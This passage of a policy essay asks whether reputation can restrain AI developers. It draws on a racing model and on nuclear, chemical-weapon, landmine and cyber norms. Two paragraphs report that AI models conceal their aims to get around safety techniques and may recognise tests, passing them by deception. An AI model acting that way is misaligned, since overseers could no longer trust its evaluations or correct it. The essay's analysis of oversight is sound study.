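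A large gain weakens restraint both by outweighing the loss of reputation and by making that loss smaller. Guzman accepts this, and says that reputation works at the margin and that strong enough incentives will outweigh it. If people come to think that every AI developer will race, racing stops being disgraceful. An executive who keeps saying that rivals leave the company no choice also lowers the standard by which others will judge the company.

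Guzman was replying to the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who doubted that treaties could solve problems involving many states. Part of their case came from Downs and Jones (2002), who argue in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* that a state has several reputations instead of one. Their example is a teenager who builds you a bad website. If he is new to the neighbourhood, you might not trust him to look after your house either, but if he has worked for you reliably for years, you conclude only that he is bad at programming.

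Downs and Jones argue that when a state breaks an agreement, it damages its reputation only for other agreements that similar pressures make hard to keep and that it values no more than the one it broke. They observe that the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations while paying its bills to NATO. Officials at each organisation judged it by its record with their own organisation.

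Guzman replies that having a separate reputation in each field makes the effect uneven but not weaker overall. If the United States values its reputation in trade and only its trade record affects that reputation, each breach of a trade agreement does more damage than it would if other conduct counted too. Reputation restrains the United States less in environmental policy, where he supposes it cares less about future deals. Downs and Jones also write that reputation "matters, just not so much as some might like". They and Guzman disagree mostly about how far a breach in one field damages a state's reputation in others.

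When a rival pulls ahead, an AI company faces similar pressure to break its promises to test models and to protect their weights, so breaking the first promise is evidence that it may break the second. A promise to keep a bank's files private is different because the bank pays for that privacy directly and would notice a leak, so it could sensibly keep buying from a company that had abandoned a pledge to slow down. Business customers may therefore impose a large loss L on a company for harming them, but almost none for putting the public at risk.

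A reputation earned in one area may affect trust in other areas more for AI companies than for governments. Downs and Jones think new states are more sensitive to reputation because others have not seen enough of their conduct to judge each field separately. Many AI companies are young too, although Downs and Jones expect the effect to fade quickly. People may also judge a leader's character rather than an organisation's record. Goldfien, Joseph and McManus, in *The Domestic Sources of International Reputation*, theorise that leaders' choices at home shape their reputations abroad, perhaps as much as their past foreign policy does. Anthropic's own list of risks includes the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If customers and researchers see a company as an extension of its founder, a broken safety promise might make them trust it less on other matters.

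### What outsiders can see

Outsiders can examine a public release on its first day, and users may find faults that the developer missed. But outsiders usually can't see how a company trained a model, or whether it is already using an untested one internally. The chance of detecting a violation, p, therefore differs greatly between norms, even within one company. A rule against releasing untested models is much more likely to work through reputation than a rule about how staff use them before release.

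Internal use is becoming harder to observe, even for the company. Anthropic told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In the same filing, it warned that misbehaving models could undermine that work, and that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims. If a company can't tell that its own model is misbehaving, outsiders are unlikely to find out in time to shame it into stopping.

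*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) distinguishes ordinary secrecy from the problem of a model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour. Courts in the United States have used a commercial program to estimate whether offenders will commit another crime. Its workings are a trade secret, but a competent statistician could check it if the owner were forced to disclose them. Disclosure helps less with a model that changes its behaviour during tests, because even complete records may not show how it behaves elsewhere. Rost's conclusions rest on one person's ratings of six cases, but the distinction is useful. Publishing records can expose a company that skipped its tests, but may not expose a model that passed them by deception.

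Better inspection can still change the decision. In the example, raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 lifts the expected loss from $380 million to $950 million, enough to make the company comply. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company whatever its competitors do, but will not slow down its most advanced work unless the rest of the industry does the same. This roughly fits the condition, since a company gives up relatively little by accepting more scrutiny but could lose the lead by slowing down when its rivals don't.

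### A race that may end soon

People usually explain a low δ by impatience, but it can also come from a belief that the current competition will soon end. Suppose a developer thinks that one company will soon build a system so powerful that its competitors no longer matter. The winner need not fear losing customers to them, and the losers may have little business left to protect. If δ is 0.8 per quarter for this reason alone, the developer sees a 59 percent chance that the race will be over within a year. At 0.95, the chance is about 19 percent.

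Some of what companies tell investors suggests a short time horizon. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems. By his account, the company says it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. That gives it a reason to value the next few quarters far more than its reputation in ten years, although it does not commit the company to any date, and one can believe in such a race without expecting a permanent winner. Voting control often lets founders take a long view, but it doesn't remove this reason, which comes from a belief about the technology and not from impatient shareholders.

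Growth offsets only a little of this. If the loss from a damaged reputation grew with the business by 5 percent a quarter, the expected loss at a δ of 0.8 would rise from $200 million to $250 million, which is still only half of the gain.

A good reputation may also be most useful to abuse at the end of a race. Downs and Jones describe work by the economist Joel Sobel in which one player's gain from cheating changes from round to round and the other player can't observe it. The first player can earn trust when little is at stake and exploit it when the stakes are high. An AI company could likewise behave well for years and then cut corners on the one system it expects to decide the race, so its record, though genuine, would be a poor guide to its most important decision.

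*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models a race of this kind with no later periods. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A high μ means that skill matters much more than cutting corners. The winner succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

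Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for hostility. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone.

Suppose n teams are competing and none knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team reduces its safety s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e to the team, so the benefit per unit of safety given up is se/μ. The reduction also raises the risk of disaster if the team wins, which it would have done anyway with probability 1/n, so the expected loss per unit is 1/n. Setting the benefit equal to the loss gives s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. The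 probability of disaster is 1 − s.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. When μ is 1, the three formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody's capability known | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
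| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

More teams make disaster more likely in every column. There is an exception when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, because only weak teams then take risks, and a larger field is less likely to have a weak winner. Less hostility always makes the race safer. Ignorance of capabilities also makes it safer. When capabilities are public, the leader bases its level of safety on its lead over the second team. If that lead is 0.1 and e is 1, the leader's safety falls to 0.1, and the probability of disaster is 0.9.

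The model leaves out reputation, but it is easy to add. Suppose five teams compete with e and μ both at 1, none of them knows any team's capability, and the winner suffers disgrace in proportion to the precautions it skipped. If the disgrace for skipping them all is as bad as losing a quarter of the prize, the same method gives a disaster risk of 60 percent, compared with 80 percent without disgrace. If it is as bad as losing the whole prize, the risk falls to 30 percent. Disgrace can therefore make a race much safer, though still dangerous. But it has to hurt a team that has just won, which is doubtful if the team no longer depends on anyone who disapproves.

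The percentages are not forecasts, because real companies release new AI models every few months and learn from failures, and several rivals stay in business, so each release is unlikely to be the last. The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down, although some precautions catch faults that would have delayed it anyway. The result about information still matters for any attempt to raise p. Publishing how carefully each company tests its AI models makes breaches easier to notice, but publishing how close each company is to the next breakthrough could make the race more dangerous. Inspectors could report on the tests and keep the technical progress confidential.

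### Safety as a selling point

If caution attracts more business than it drives away, G is negative and the company has reason to follow the norm without any threat. Anthropic makes this argument about itself. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which developers compete to be careful and still succeed commercially. Its revenue is compatible with this argument, since it is known for warning about its own products and has become one of the largest companies in the industry. But it is hard to say how much its reputation for safety contributed, because customers may simply have liked its models.

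Recruitment provides better evidence of what a reputation for caution is worth. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough. Most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and its reputation for caution attracted skilled people who might not have joined another AI company. That reputation may matter less now that Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, many of whom probably joined for other reasons. It also exposes Anthropic to accusations of betrayal that a company without such a reputation would not face, as the resignation of one of its researchers in September 2026 showed. Several of its sharpest critics were once sympathetic to it.

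Caution can please one audience and anger another. In February 2026, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic later warned that the dispute could lead other customers to delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. It also told investors that its views on AI safety could bring "political backlash" (Stanciuc, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, 2026). Anthropic's refusal is some of the best evidence that a developer will give up business for a principle, but it doesn't show that the company gained more than it lost by doing so.

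Businesses have a reason to pay for safety that protects them. A model that leaks files or deletes a database harms the company using it, so careful testing makes the product better. But customers gain little from precautions that protect only other people, such as a model's refusal to help somebody else make a biological weapon, unless they fear being associated with the scandal if the model did help.

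Insurers could in principle close part of this gap by charging careless developers more. For ordinary claims, such as a faulty product or a data leak, they can base premiums on past losses. But Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. A company also can't lose more than it owns, however much it harms others, so even an insurer that knew exactly how careful each developer was would have little reason to charge for the worst outcomes.

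## What do the taboos on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons and landmines show?

A government that is losing a war has more to gain from breaking a norm than an AI company has from releasing a model a month early, and no court is likely to stop it in time. If disgrace has kept governments from using certain weapons under that kind of pressure, it might also restrain a company. But governments also leave weapons unused because the enemy might retaliate, the weapons don't work very well, or inspectors have taken them away.

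### Nuclear weapons in three American wars

*The Nuclear Taboo* (Tannenwald, 1999) lists cases in which fear of retaliation, the usual explanation for why no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, does not explain the restraint. For roughly ten years after Hiroshima, the Soviet Union had little or no ability to hit back at the United States. North Vietnam never had nuclear weapons, and the United States dropped conventional explosives on Vietnam equal to dozens of Hiroshima bombs. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982, and Argentina's decision to attack a nuclear power suggests that it expected a conventional response. The Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan rather than use nuclear weapons.

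Tannenwald argues that nuclear weapons acquired a stigma after 1945 and that their non-use cannot be explained without it, though she does not claim that it explains most of the record. The stigma affected American leaders through their reputation with voters at home and with governments and publics abroad, and through their own belief that using the bomb was wrong.

President Truman felt both kinds of restraint during the Korean War. In late November 1950, after Chinese troops entered the war, he gave the impression at a press conference that he was considering using atomic weapons. British Prime Minister Clement Attlee rushed to Washington, and officials from poorer countries suggested that Americans would use such weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. A State Department officer had already warned that the world saw the bomb as "a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning". Truman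 later recalled that he could not bring himself to order the slaughter of 25 million people.

Truman's generals also had practical objections. They had too few bombs to spare any from the defence of Europe, they saw few good targets in Korea, and they feared that an indecisive strike would make the bomb less frightening elsewhere. Tannenwald suspects that the norm influenced some of these judgements. Officers tended to find suitable targets only if they wanted to use the bomb. In March 1951, researchers told the American commander that there were many large targets but his forces were badly prepared to hit them. Tannenwald attributes this poor preparation partly to Truman's reluctance to treat the bomb as an ordinary weapon. If she is right, moral discomfort helped create an obstacle that later looked purely military.

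Truman's successor, Eisenhower, is a better test of reputation because he did not share the norm. His National Security Council discussed using atomic weapons in Korea seven times in the spring of 1953. The American stockpile had grown from 250 bombs in 1949 to 1,187, so scarcity was no longer a reason to hold back. Eisenhower wanted to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons", but his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, admitted that world opinion made it impossible to use the weapons for the time being. They were speaking privately to their own advisers, so they had no reason to exaggerate the obstacle.

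But nobody knows whether fear of condemnation would have continued to prevent an atomic attack. In May 1953 the council approved a plan to attack China, partly with atomic weapons, if the peace talks broke down. China accepted terms within weeks. The fear had held off an atomic attack for a time, but the war ended for other reasons.

By the Vietnam War, officials found it hard even to discuss using nuclear weapons. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the military, tried to interest State Department planners in small nuclear weapons. One design would have used a nuclear explosion only to propel conventional weapons at the target. The planners rejected it as firmly as the others, because they objected to any nuclear explosion in war, whatever its effects. In 1968 the American commander in Vietnam set up a secret group to study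 nuclear options for relieving a besieged garrison at Khe Sanh. Washington closed it down for fear of a leak, but rumours still got out and caused an outcry.

Low-yield weapons could have destroyed ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, who advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson on national security, recalled that fear of Soviet or Chinese nuclear retaliation played little part in the decision not to use them. Leaders did worry that China would send troops, as it had in Korea, and that the United States might then need nuclear weapons to win a much larger war. They also worried about their country's standing. A senior official warned Johnson in 1965 that people would accuse the United States of using the bomb only on non-white people. Robert McNamara, who had been defence secretary, insisted in 1997 that world opinion had not influenced the decision, and that he and his colleagues had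 simply thought using nuclear weapons was wrong and militarily undesirable. Tannenwald finds his dismissal of world opinion implausible, given how much public opposition influenced the rest of the war.

President Nixon probably had no such scruples. In 1969 his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, helped develop Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive attack on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes. Nixon cancelled it after huge protests that October. He wrote in his memoirs that using nuclear weapons would have caused an uproar and damaged American foreign policy "on all fronts", and his chief of staff worried about the 1972 election. This is close to a clear case of restraint by reputation, since Nixon had the weapons and apparently wanted a knockout blow. But Duck Hook also involved bombing cities, mining harbours and invading the North. The protesters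 opposed the war as a whole, so Nixon might have cancelled the plan even without a nuclear option. Kissinger later denied that the government had ever considered nuclear use in a concrete crisis.

In the Gulf War of 1991, American and allied ships carried nearly a thousand nuclear weapons to the region. President George H. W. Bush had decided in December 1990 not to use them even if Iraq attacked with chemical weapons. One army planner said that using them would lose the moral high ground, and officials feared that even threatening to use them could split the coalition against Iraq. Tannenwald rightly argues that leaders would not think of nuclear weapons as a last resort if they did not already regard them as different from other weapons. But the war is a weak test of the norm against using them, because the coalition could win comfortably without them and so gave up much less than the United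 States had in Vietnam.

She also noticed that disgust at nuclear weapons drew attention away from other destruction. The coalition wrecked Iraq's electricity and water systems, and many civilians later died of disease and lack of food, water and medical care. It also used fuel-air explosives, which officials compared to small nuclear weapons. A norm against one recognisable act can therefore make an equally harmful one easier to excuse. If everyone watches an AI developer for careless public releases, it might do its riskiest work on a model it never releases.

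T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call this record a tradition. In *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that leaders did consider using nuclear weapons and refrained largely because they feared for their country's reputation and did not want to set a precedent. Eisenhower and Nixon fit his account better than they fit a strict taboo, under which leaders would not consider using the weapons at all. Paul's account is also more encouraging about what reputation can do by itself, because it implies that other people's disgust can deter leaders who do not find an act repugnant themselves.

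### Do ordinary people reject nuclear weapons?

In a poll at the end of the Second World War, 53.5 percent of Americans approved of dropping both atomic bombs on Japan, and another 22.7 percent wished Truman had quickly dropped many more. By 2015, only 28.5 percent supported dropping both and 2.9 percent wanted more, according to the security website War on the Rocks. But people may judge a past war differently from one in which their own soldiers are dying, so political scientists began to test the taboo with invented crises.

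In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans how the president should destroy an al-Qaeda laboratory in Syria that was making a nuclear weapon. About a fifth of those told that nuclear and conventional strikes were equally likely to succeed preferred the nuclear strike, compared with about half of those told that the nuclear strike was twice as likely to succeed. People who opposed it seemed mainly afraid that it would encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Most respondents were therefore weighing the consequences of a nuclear strike rather than observing a taboo.

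In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino (2017) gave a representative sample of Americans a choice like Truman's in 1945. In their scenario, Iran had attacked the United States, which could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. Fifty-six percent preferred the bomb. *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?* reports that another group was offered a conventional air attack that would kill just as many civilians, and 67 percent preferred it to the invasion. The gap of 11 percentage points is a rough measure of how much the word "nuclear" mattered. Some people objected to the weapon itself, but far more were willing to kill the civilians by either method.

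Even when the death toll rose to 2 million Iranian civilians, about 60 percent of respondents said they would approve of the strike, according to Stanford University (2017). This figure probably overstates how many people wanted the attack, because approving of a decision the president has already made is easier than choosing it oneself.

In one version of the study, respondents could also choose a peace deal that left Iran's supreme leader unpunished but without political power. About as many chose the deal as chose the nuclear strike, according to The Journalist's Resource, a guide to research for reporters. A survey that offers only a bloody invasion or a nuclear strike may therefore exaggerate how willing people are to use nuclear weapons when diplomats have found another option.

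*The Stopping Power of Norms* (Carpenter and Montgomery, 2020) repeated a central question from the 2017 study with some changes and reached a more hopeful conclusion. More than 80 percent of Americans agreed at least somewhat that nobody should ever attack civilians in war, and those who agreed were less likely to approve of the strike. UMass Amherst reported that asking people to think about law and ethics beforehand made them much less likely to support it. The norm existed, but many people needed a reminder before they applied it. In a real crisis, that reminder would have to come from journalists, lawyers or opponents of the government, while a president who wanted the strike would be arguing for it.

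In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) reran the Iranian scenario in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults from a paid online panel. The predicted number of American soldiers killed in the ground war varied between groups. The bomb would save all of these soldiers, except in one pair of groups, where it would save only some.

| American deaths expected in the ground war | Preferred a strike killing 100,000 civilians | Preferred a strike killing 2 million civilians |
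|---|---|---|
| Not mentioned | 13.8% | 14.8% |
| 40,000 | 50% | 35.9% |

Support rose with the number of soldiers at risk, whereas it would have stayed low if most people held a taboo in the strict sense. About one in seven respondents chose a strike even when the article mentioned no American deaths, but half still refused the smaller strike when the number of soldiers at risk was highest. People who agreed with at least five of eight harsh positions on punishment, such as support for the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to back a nuclear strike as people who agreed with one or none.

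Later in the survey, Slovic and colleagues let everyone choose among the ground war, the smaller bomb and the larger bomb. Among people who had at first seen only the larger bomb, adding the smaller one raised total support for a nuclear strike. Killing 100,000 people was apparently more acceptable when the alternative of killing 2 million was also offered. Among people who had first seen the smaller bomb, total support hardly changed (31.6 to 32.2 percent). AI developers often compare themselves to a less careful rival, and the experiment suggests that such comparisons can weaken an objection even if nobody has answered it.

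The nuclear taboo may survive among the people who would decide whether to use the weapons, even if most voters feel it only weakly. *Elite–Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (Logan, 2025) put similar questions to the American public and to a sample of military officers and strategists, and found the professionals significantly more reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Members of the public who knew more about nuclear weapons, or cared more about the issue, answered more like the professionals. AI researchers are also better informed than the public, but many own shares in the company whose product they would be delaying, whereas an officer earns nothing extra by recommending a nuclear strike.

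The experiments also leave out much of what worried presidents. Respondents chose between numbers of deaths and did not have to face an alarmed ally, a divided coalition or a vote at the United Nations, so their answers measure conviction better than fear of disgrace. But other surveys cast some doubt on whether foreign publics would be as outraged as presidents feared. A researcher writing in Lawfare, a website on law and security, described experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 percent of respondents supported nuclear use by a foreign country. They were no less supportive when an ally or partner dropped the bomb than when their own government did. The targets had no nuclear weapons, and support might well be lower if they did. Eisenhower and Nixon may have overestimated the condemnation they would have faced, but their fear of it could still restrain them.

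### How gas became a forbidden weapon

People can feel more disgust at a less destructive weapon. *The Lesser Evil?*, Smetana's survey experiment with 2,350 American and British citizens, found that people were more opposed to using chemical weapons than nuclear ones, even though they correctly judged nuclear weapons to be more destructive and less discriminating.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price traces the taboo to a series of partly accidental events. He doubts that governments reject gas simply because it is cruel, since they accept high explosives, which tear people apart. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to use shells designed only to spread poisonous gas. No army had such shells, so the promise required little of anyone, but it put gas in a separate category before soldiers could get used to it. In April 1915, Germany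 released chlorine from cylinders near Ypres in Belgium, and people defending the attack could argue that the rule covered only shells. Both sides soon fired gas shells as well.

After the war, American chemical manufacturers exaggerated the power of gas to get government protection for their industry, and this helped make the weapon more hated. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited its use in war, but members could still make and store gas, and many reserved the right to use it if an enemy did so first. Italy used it in Ethiopia in the 1930s, and Japan used it in China. Price connects such cases with the idea that "civilised" nations had to observe the rule only among themselves.

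The major powers mostly kept gas off the battlefields of the Second World War, although they killed civilians on an enormous scale by other means, and Germany murdered millions of people in gas chambers. Fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation for this restraint. In 1943 President Roosevelt promised that the United States would not use gas first and threatened to answer any attack in kind. Gas was also impractical, because wind could blow it back, troops with masks could survive it, and an army that used it had to fight in protective clothing. Price accepts that such considerations mattered, but points out that armies prepare for other awkward weapons without asking whether using them is legitimate. The evidence from this war does not show how much the stigma contributed beyond the fear of retaliation.

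It was easy for states to renounce poison gas shells in 1899 because no one yet depended on them. Campaigners for AI norms might draw some encouragement from this, since a company finds it easier to renounce a practice before it has customers for it. But states broke the 1899 promise within a year of the outbreak of the First World War.

### Iraq, Syria and Ukraine

Iraq began using mustard gas against Iranian troops in 1983 and later used nerve agents. United Nations investigators confirmed in 1984 that chemical weapons had been used, and in 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name. Iraq kept using chemical weapons, and in March 1988 its forces killed up to 5,000 people with them in the Kurdish town of Halabja. Some Western governments restricted exports of the ingredients, but the countries best placed to shame Iraq had a stronger interest in its survival. The United States went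 on sharing intelligence with Iraq because it did not want Iran to win.

Iraq did not use its chemical weapons against the far more powerful American forces in 1991. American officials had hinted that they would retaliate with nuclear weapons, a policy that Secretary of State James Baker called "calculated ambiguity". By Tannenwald's account, they did not intend to do so. After the war, United Nations inspectors, backed by economic sanctions, found and destroyed most of Iraq's remaining chemical weapons. Nothing in this record suggests that Iraq's leaders stopped out of shame.

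In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Obama had warned Syria's government a year earlier that using chemical weapons would cross a red line, and he now prepared to bomb Syria. Under a deal between Russia and the United States, Syria then joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans the weapons altogether, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Moral outrage helps explain why Obama cared about gas in a war that had already killed around 100,000 people by other means. But Syria gave its chemicals to inspectors when it was facing an attack.

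Syria did not give up all its chemical weapons. Its forces went on to use chlorine, which is hard to confiscate because it has ordinary industrial uses, and in 2017 they used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun. The United States responded with missile strikes, and did so again with Britain and France after an attack on Douma in 2018. Syria denied responsibility throughout, with Russia's support.

Russia has faced similar accusations over its war in Ukraine. In May 2024 the American government concluded that Russian forces had used chloropicrin, a choking agent used in the First World War, and tear gas to drive soldiers out of their trenches. Police may use tear gas, but the convention prohibits it as a method of warfare. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which carries out the convention's inspections, later found tear gas in samples from the front but did not say who had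 used it. Dutch and German intelligence agencies reported in 2025 that Russia's use of these chemicals had become widespread. Russia denies the accusations.

| User | Criticism and loss of standing | Force, sanctions and inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1983–88 | United Nations findings and Security Council condemnation | Export controls during the war; sanctions and inspectors after 1991 |
| Syria, from 2013 | Public findings of guilt and repeated condemnation | Threat of bombing and supervised removal in 2013–14; missile strikes in 2017 and 2018; economic sanctions; loss of treaty voting rights in 2021 |
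| Russia in Ukraine | Public accusations; failure to win re-election to the inspection body's executive council in 2023 | Economic sanctions by the United States, Britain and the European Union |

Criticism alone did not stop any of these governments. Russia lost standing when members voted against it in 2023, but they may have been reacting to the invasion as a whole. The governments' denials, like the excuses that Finnemore and Sikkink look for, show that the norm existed. Denial may also have affected how they used chemical weapons, because an army that has to hide its chemical attacks will find it harder to make them large or to boast of their success.

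The victims were Iranian conscripts, Kurdish villagers and Syrian rebels, who could not retaliate with gas and mostly had poor protection against it. Governments have broken the norm mainly where it was safest and most useful to do so, as a sceptic about taboos would predict. It is harder for the sceptic to explain why many countries that could easily make gas and face weak neighbours have never tried to. Some of them have no use for it, but that is unlikely to be true of them all.

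### A treaty without the largest powers

Anti-personnel landmines kill civilians for decades after a war, and in the early 1990s most armies considered them ordinary equipment. A group of aid and human rights organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Its members treated injured people, cleared minefields and could describe in detail the injuries mines caused, including to children. They put the burden on generals to justify the weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross helped by publishing a 1996 study in which military experts questioned whether mines had been of much use in past wars.

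Official talks on landmines in Geneva worked by consensus, so any reluctant power could weaken the result. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, bypassed them by inviting all willing governments to return to Ottawa in just over a year and sign a complete ban. The treaty could then go ahead without the United States, Russia or China, none of which joined, and negotiators did not have to weaken the text to satisfy them. The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, store or transfer anti-personnel mines.

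Some countries outside the treaty also changed their conduct. Legal international trade in the mines almost ceased. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, before the treaty existed, and has hardly used them since 1991. Its government later promised to give them up everywhere except Korea, abandoned that policy in 2020 and restored it in 2022. China cut its stockpile and stopped exporting. But the United States had less use for mines during those years than a country that expects an invasion, because it fought mostly in Iraq and Afghanistan, where it was usually trying to move around rather than hold a fixed line. Russia, which expected to defend fixed lines in Ukraine, laid mines there on a vast scale after 2022.

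A similar coalition produced the Convention on Cluster Munitions in 2008. These weapons scatter small bombs over a wide area, and some explode only later, when a farmer or a child disturbs them. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine did not join, but the stigma affected at least one company. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making them, citing falling orders and a political climate that made export approvals hard to get. Since the approvals came from the government, this was partly enforcement, but the government was responding to public anger at Saudi Arabia's use of the weapons in Yemen.

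### When security got worse

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines more valuable to Russia's neighbours. In July 2023 the United States began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine, which was short of ordinary shells. In November 2024 it agreed to send anti-personnel mines too, although Ukraine had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and the United States had promised to limit mines to Korea. Several allies expressed regret, but none broke with either country over it.

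Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention in March 2025, the first member to do so. That same month, the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because Russia and Belarus had become more dangerous. Finland soon announced that it would leave too. The withdrawals of the three Baltic states took effect in December 2025, Finland's in January 2026 and Poland's in February 2026. Under the treaty, a country at war cannot complete its withdrawal until the war ends, so Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending its membership, which the treaty does not provide for.

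The departing governments gave the required six months' notice, explained themselves in public and promised to keep obeying the other laws of war. As McKeown argued about torture, such openness may harm a norm more than secret violations do. Acting together also reduced the disgrace, because four defence ministers giving the same explanation looked like allies with a shared policy, while a country leaving alone might have looked like a rogue. Each departure made the next one easier, as in Granovetter's threshold model.

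Norway also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, argued that leaving would weaken the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines. Norway's border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's and runs through difficult northern terrain, so Norway may need mines less. It also hosted the negotiations that produced the treaty's text, and its governments have long taken pride in this kind of diplomacy. Its decision fits the idea that a norm restrains a country most when it has become part of how the country sees itself. Finland had joined only in 2012, after years of reluctance from its military.

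More than 160 countries belonged to the treaty before the withdrawals began, and most of them did not leave. But most members do not face a large hostile army across a land border, so the objection from Downs and colleagues applies with some force. The treaty required little of many members, and several of those for whom it came to require a great deal withdrew. The treaty was still not a failure, because its members destroyed tens of millions of mines that can no longer injure anyone.

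### Using a weapon and building one

The nuclear taboo applies to using nuclear weapons first in war. It has never prevented nuclear-armed countries from building more. The American stockpile more than quadrupled between 1949 and 1953, just as the stigma was taking hold, and Dulles complained about spending vast sums on weapons the country could not use. The Geneva Protocol likewise left its members free to stockpile gas. Both norms were easier to accept because a government could obey them and still keep the weapons in case it later decided to use them.

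A limit on developing a weapon requires much more trust in advance than a limit on using it, because a country that has not built the weapon may need years to catch up if its rivals cheat. Violations are also harder to see. A nuclear explosion or a gas attack happens on a particular day and leaves victims, and Cohen's audience in 1965 could recognise the line at once, whatever the size of the bomb. Research happens gradually and indoors, often with equipment that has innocent uses, so it may be finished before outsiders can prove what it was for.

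The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a warning about relying on stigma. It banned the development and possession of biological weapons, which almost everyone found abhorrent, but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped to sponsor the treaty and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Because it was secret, there had been little chance of shaming the Soviet Union into stopping it.

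Limits on weapons development have worked better when compliance was verified. By 2023, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention had confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, about 72,000 tonnes. Inspectors also monitor nuclear material in countries that have promised not to build a bomb. Stigma may still contribute. Tannenwald notes that Sweden, Switzerland and Australia once expected to acquire nuclear weapons as a matter of course, and that few such countries think this way now. Australia could rely on American protection, but Sweden and Switzerland had no formal guarantee, so protection by an ally cannot fully explain why they stopped. However, these countries had never possessed nuclear weapons, and forgoing them is probably easier than dismantling an arsenal or abandoning a lead.

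Norms on AI can concern either use or development. Norms on use include rules against letting an AI model launch nuclear weapons or selling one that helps people make nerve gas. Breaking these rules could leave evidence that outsiders recognise. A rule against training a model that its developer cannot control concerns development. The developer may break it before deciding to use the model for anything, perhaps without knowing it. The weapons record gives some reason to think that norms on use can work even without enforcement, but very little reason to think that norms on development can work unless somebody can inspect the work.

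## Have the UN's voluntary cyber norms changed what states do?

When a cyberattack cuts off a city's electricity, the power company may not know who launched it, whereas soldiers in a gas attack usually know which army they are facing. Governments have agreed at the United Nations on norms for cyber operations, with no penalties or inspectors. In some ways these norms are a closer parallel to promises about AI than the weapons treaties are. They concern software, which people can write, copy and use in secret, and the governments that drafted them include those of the United States and China, where most frontier AI developers have their headquarters.

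### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Russia proposed a binding agreement on cybersecurity in 1998. James Lewis, who advised a later round of the UN talks, writes in *UN Norms*, published in 2026 by the British defence institute RUSI, that Russia was far behind in the technology and hoped to limit the American military's use of it. The United States and its allies distrusted the proposal, and the UN set up groups of governmental experts instead. According to Paul Meyer's *Global Cyber Security* (2026), governments nominated 15 to 20 experts, who met in private and issued a report only if they all agreed.

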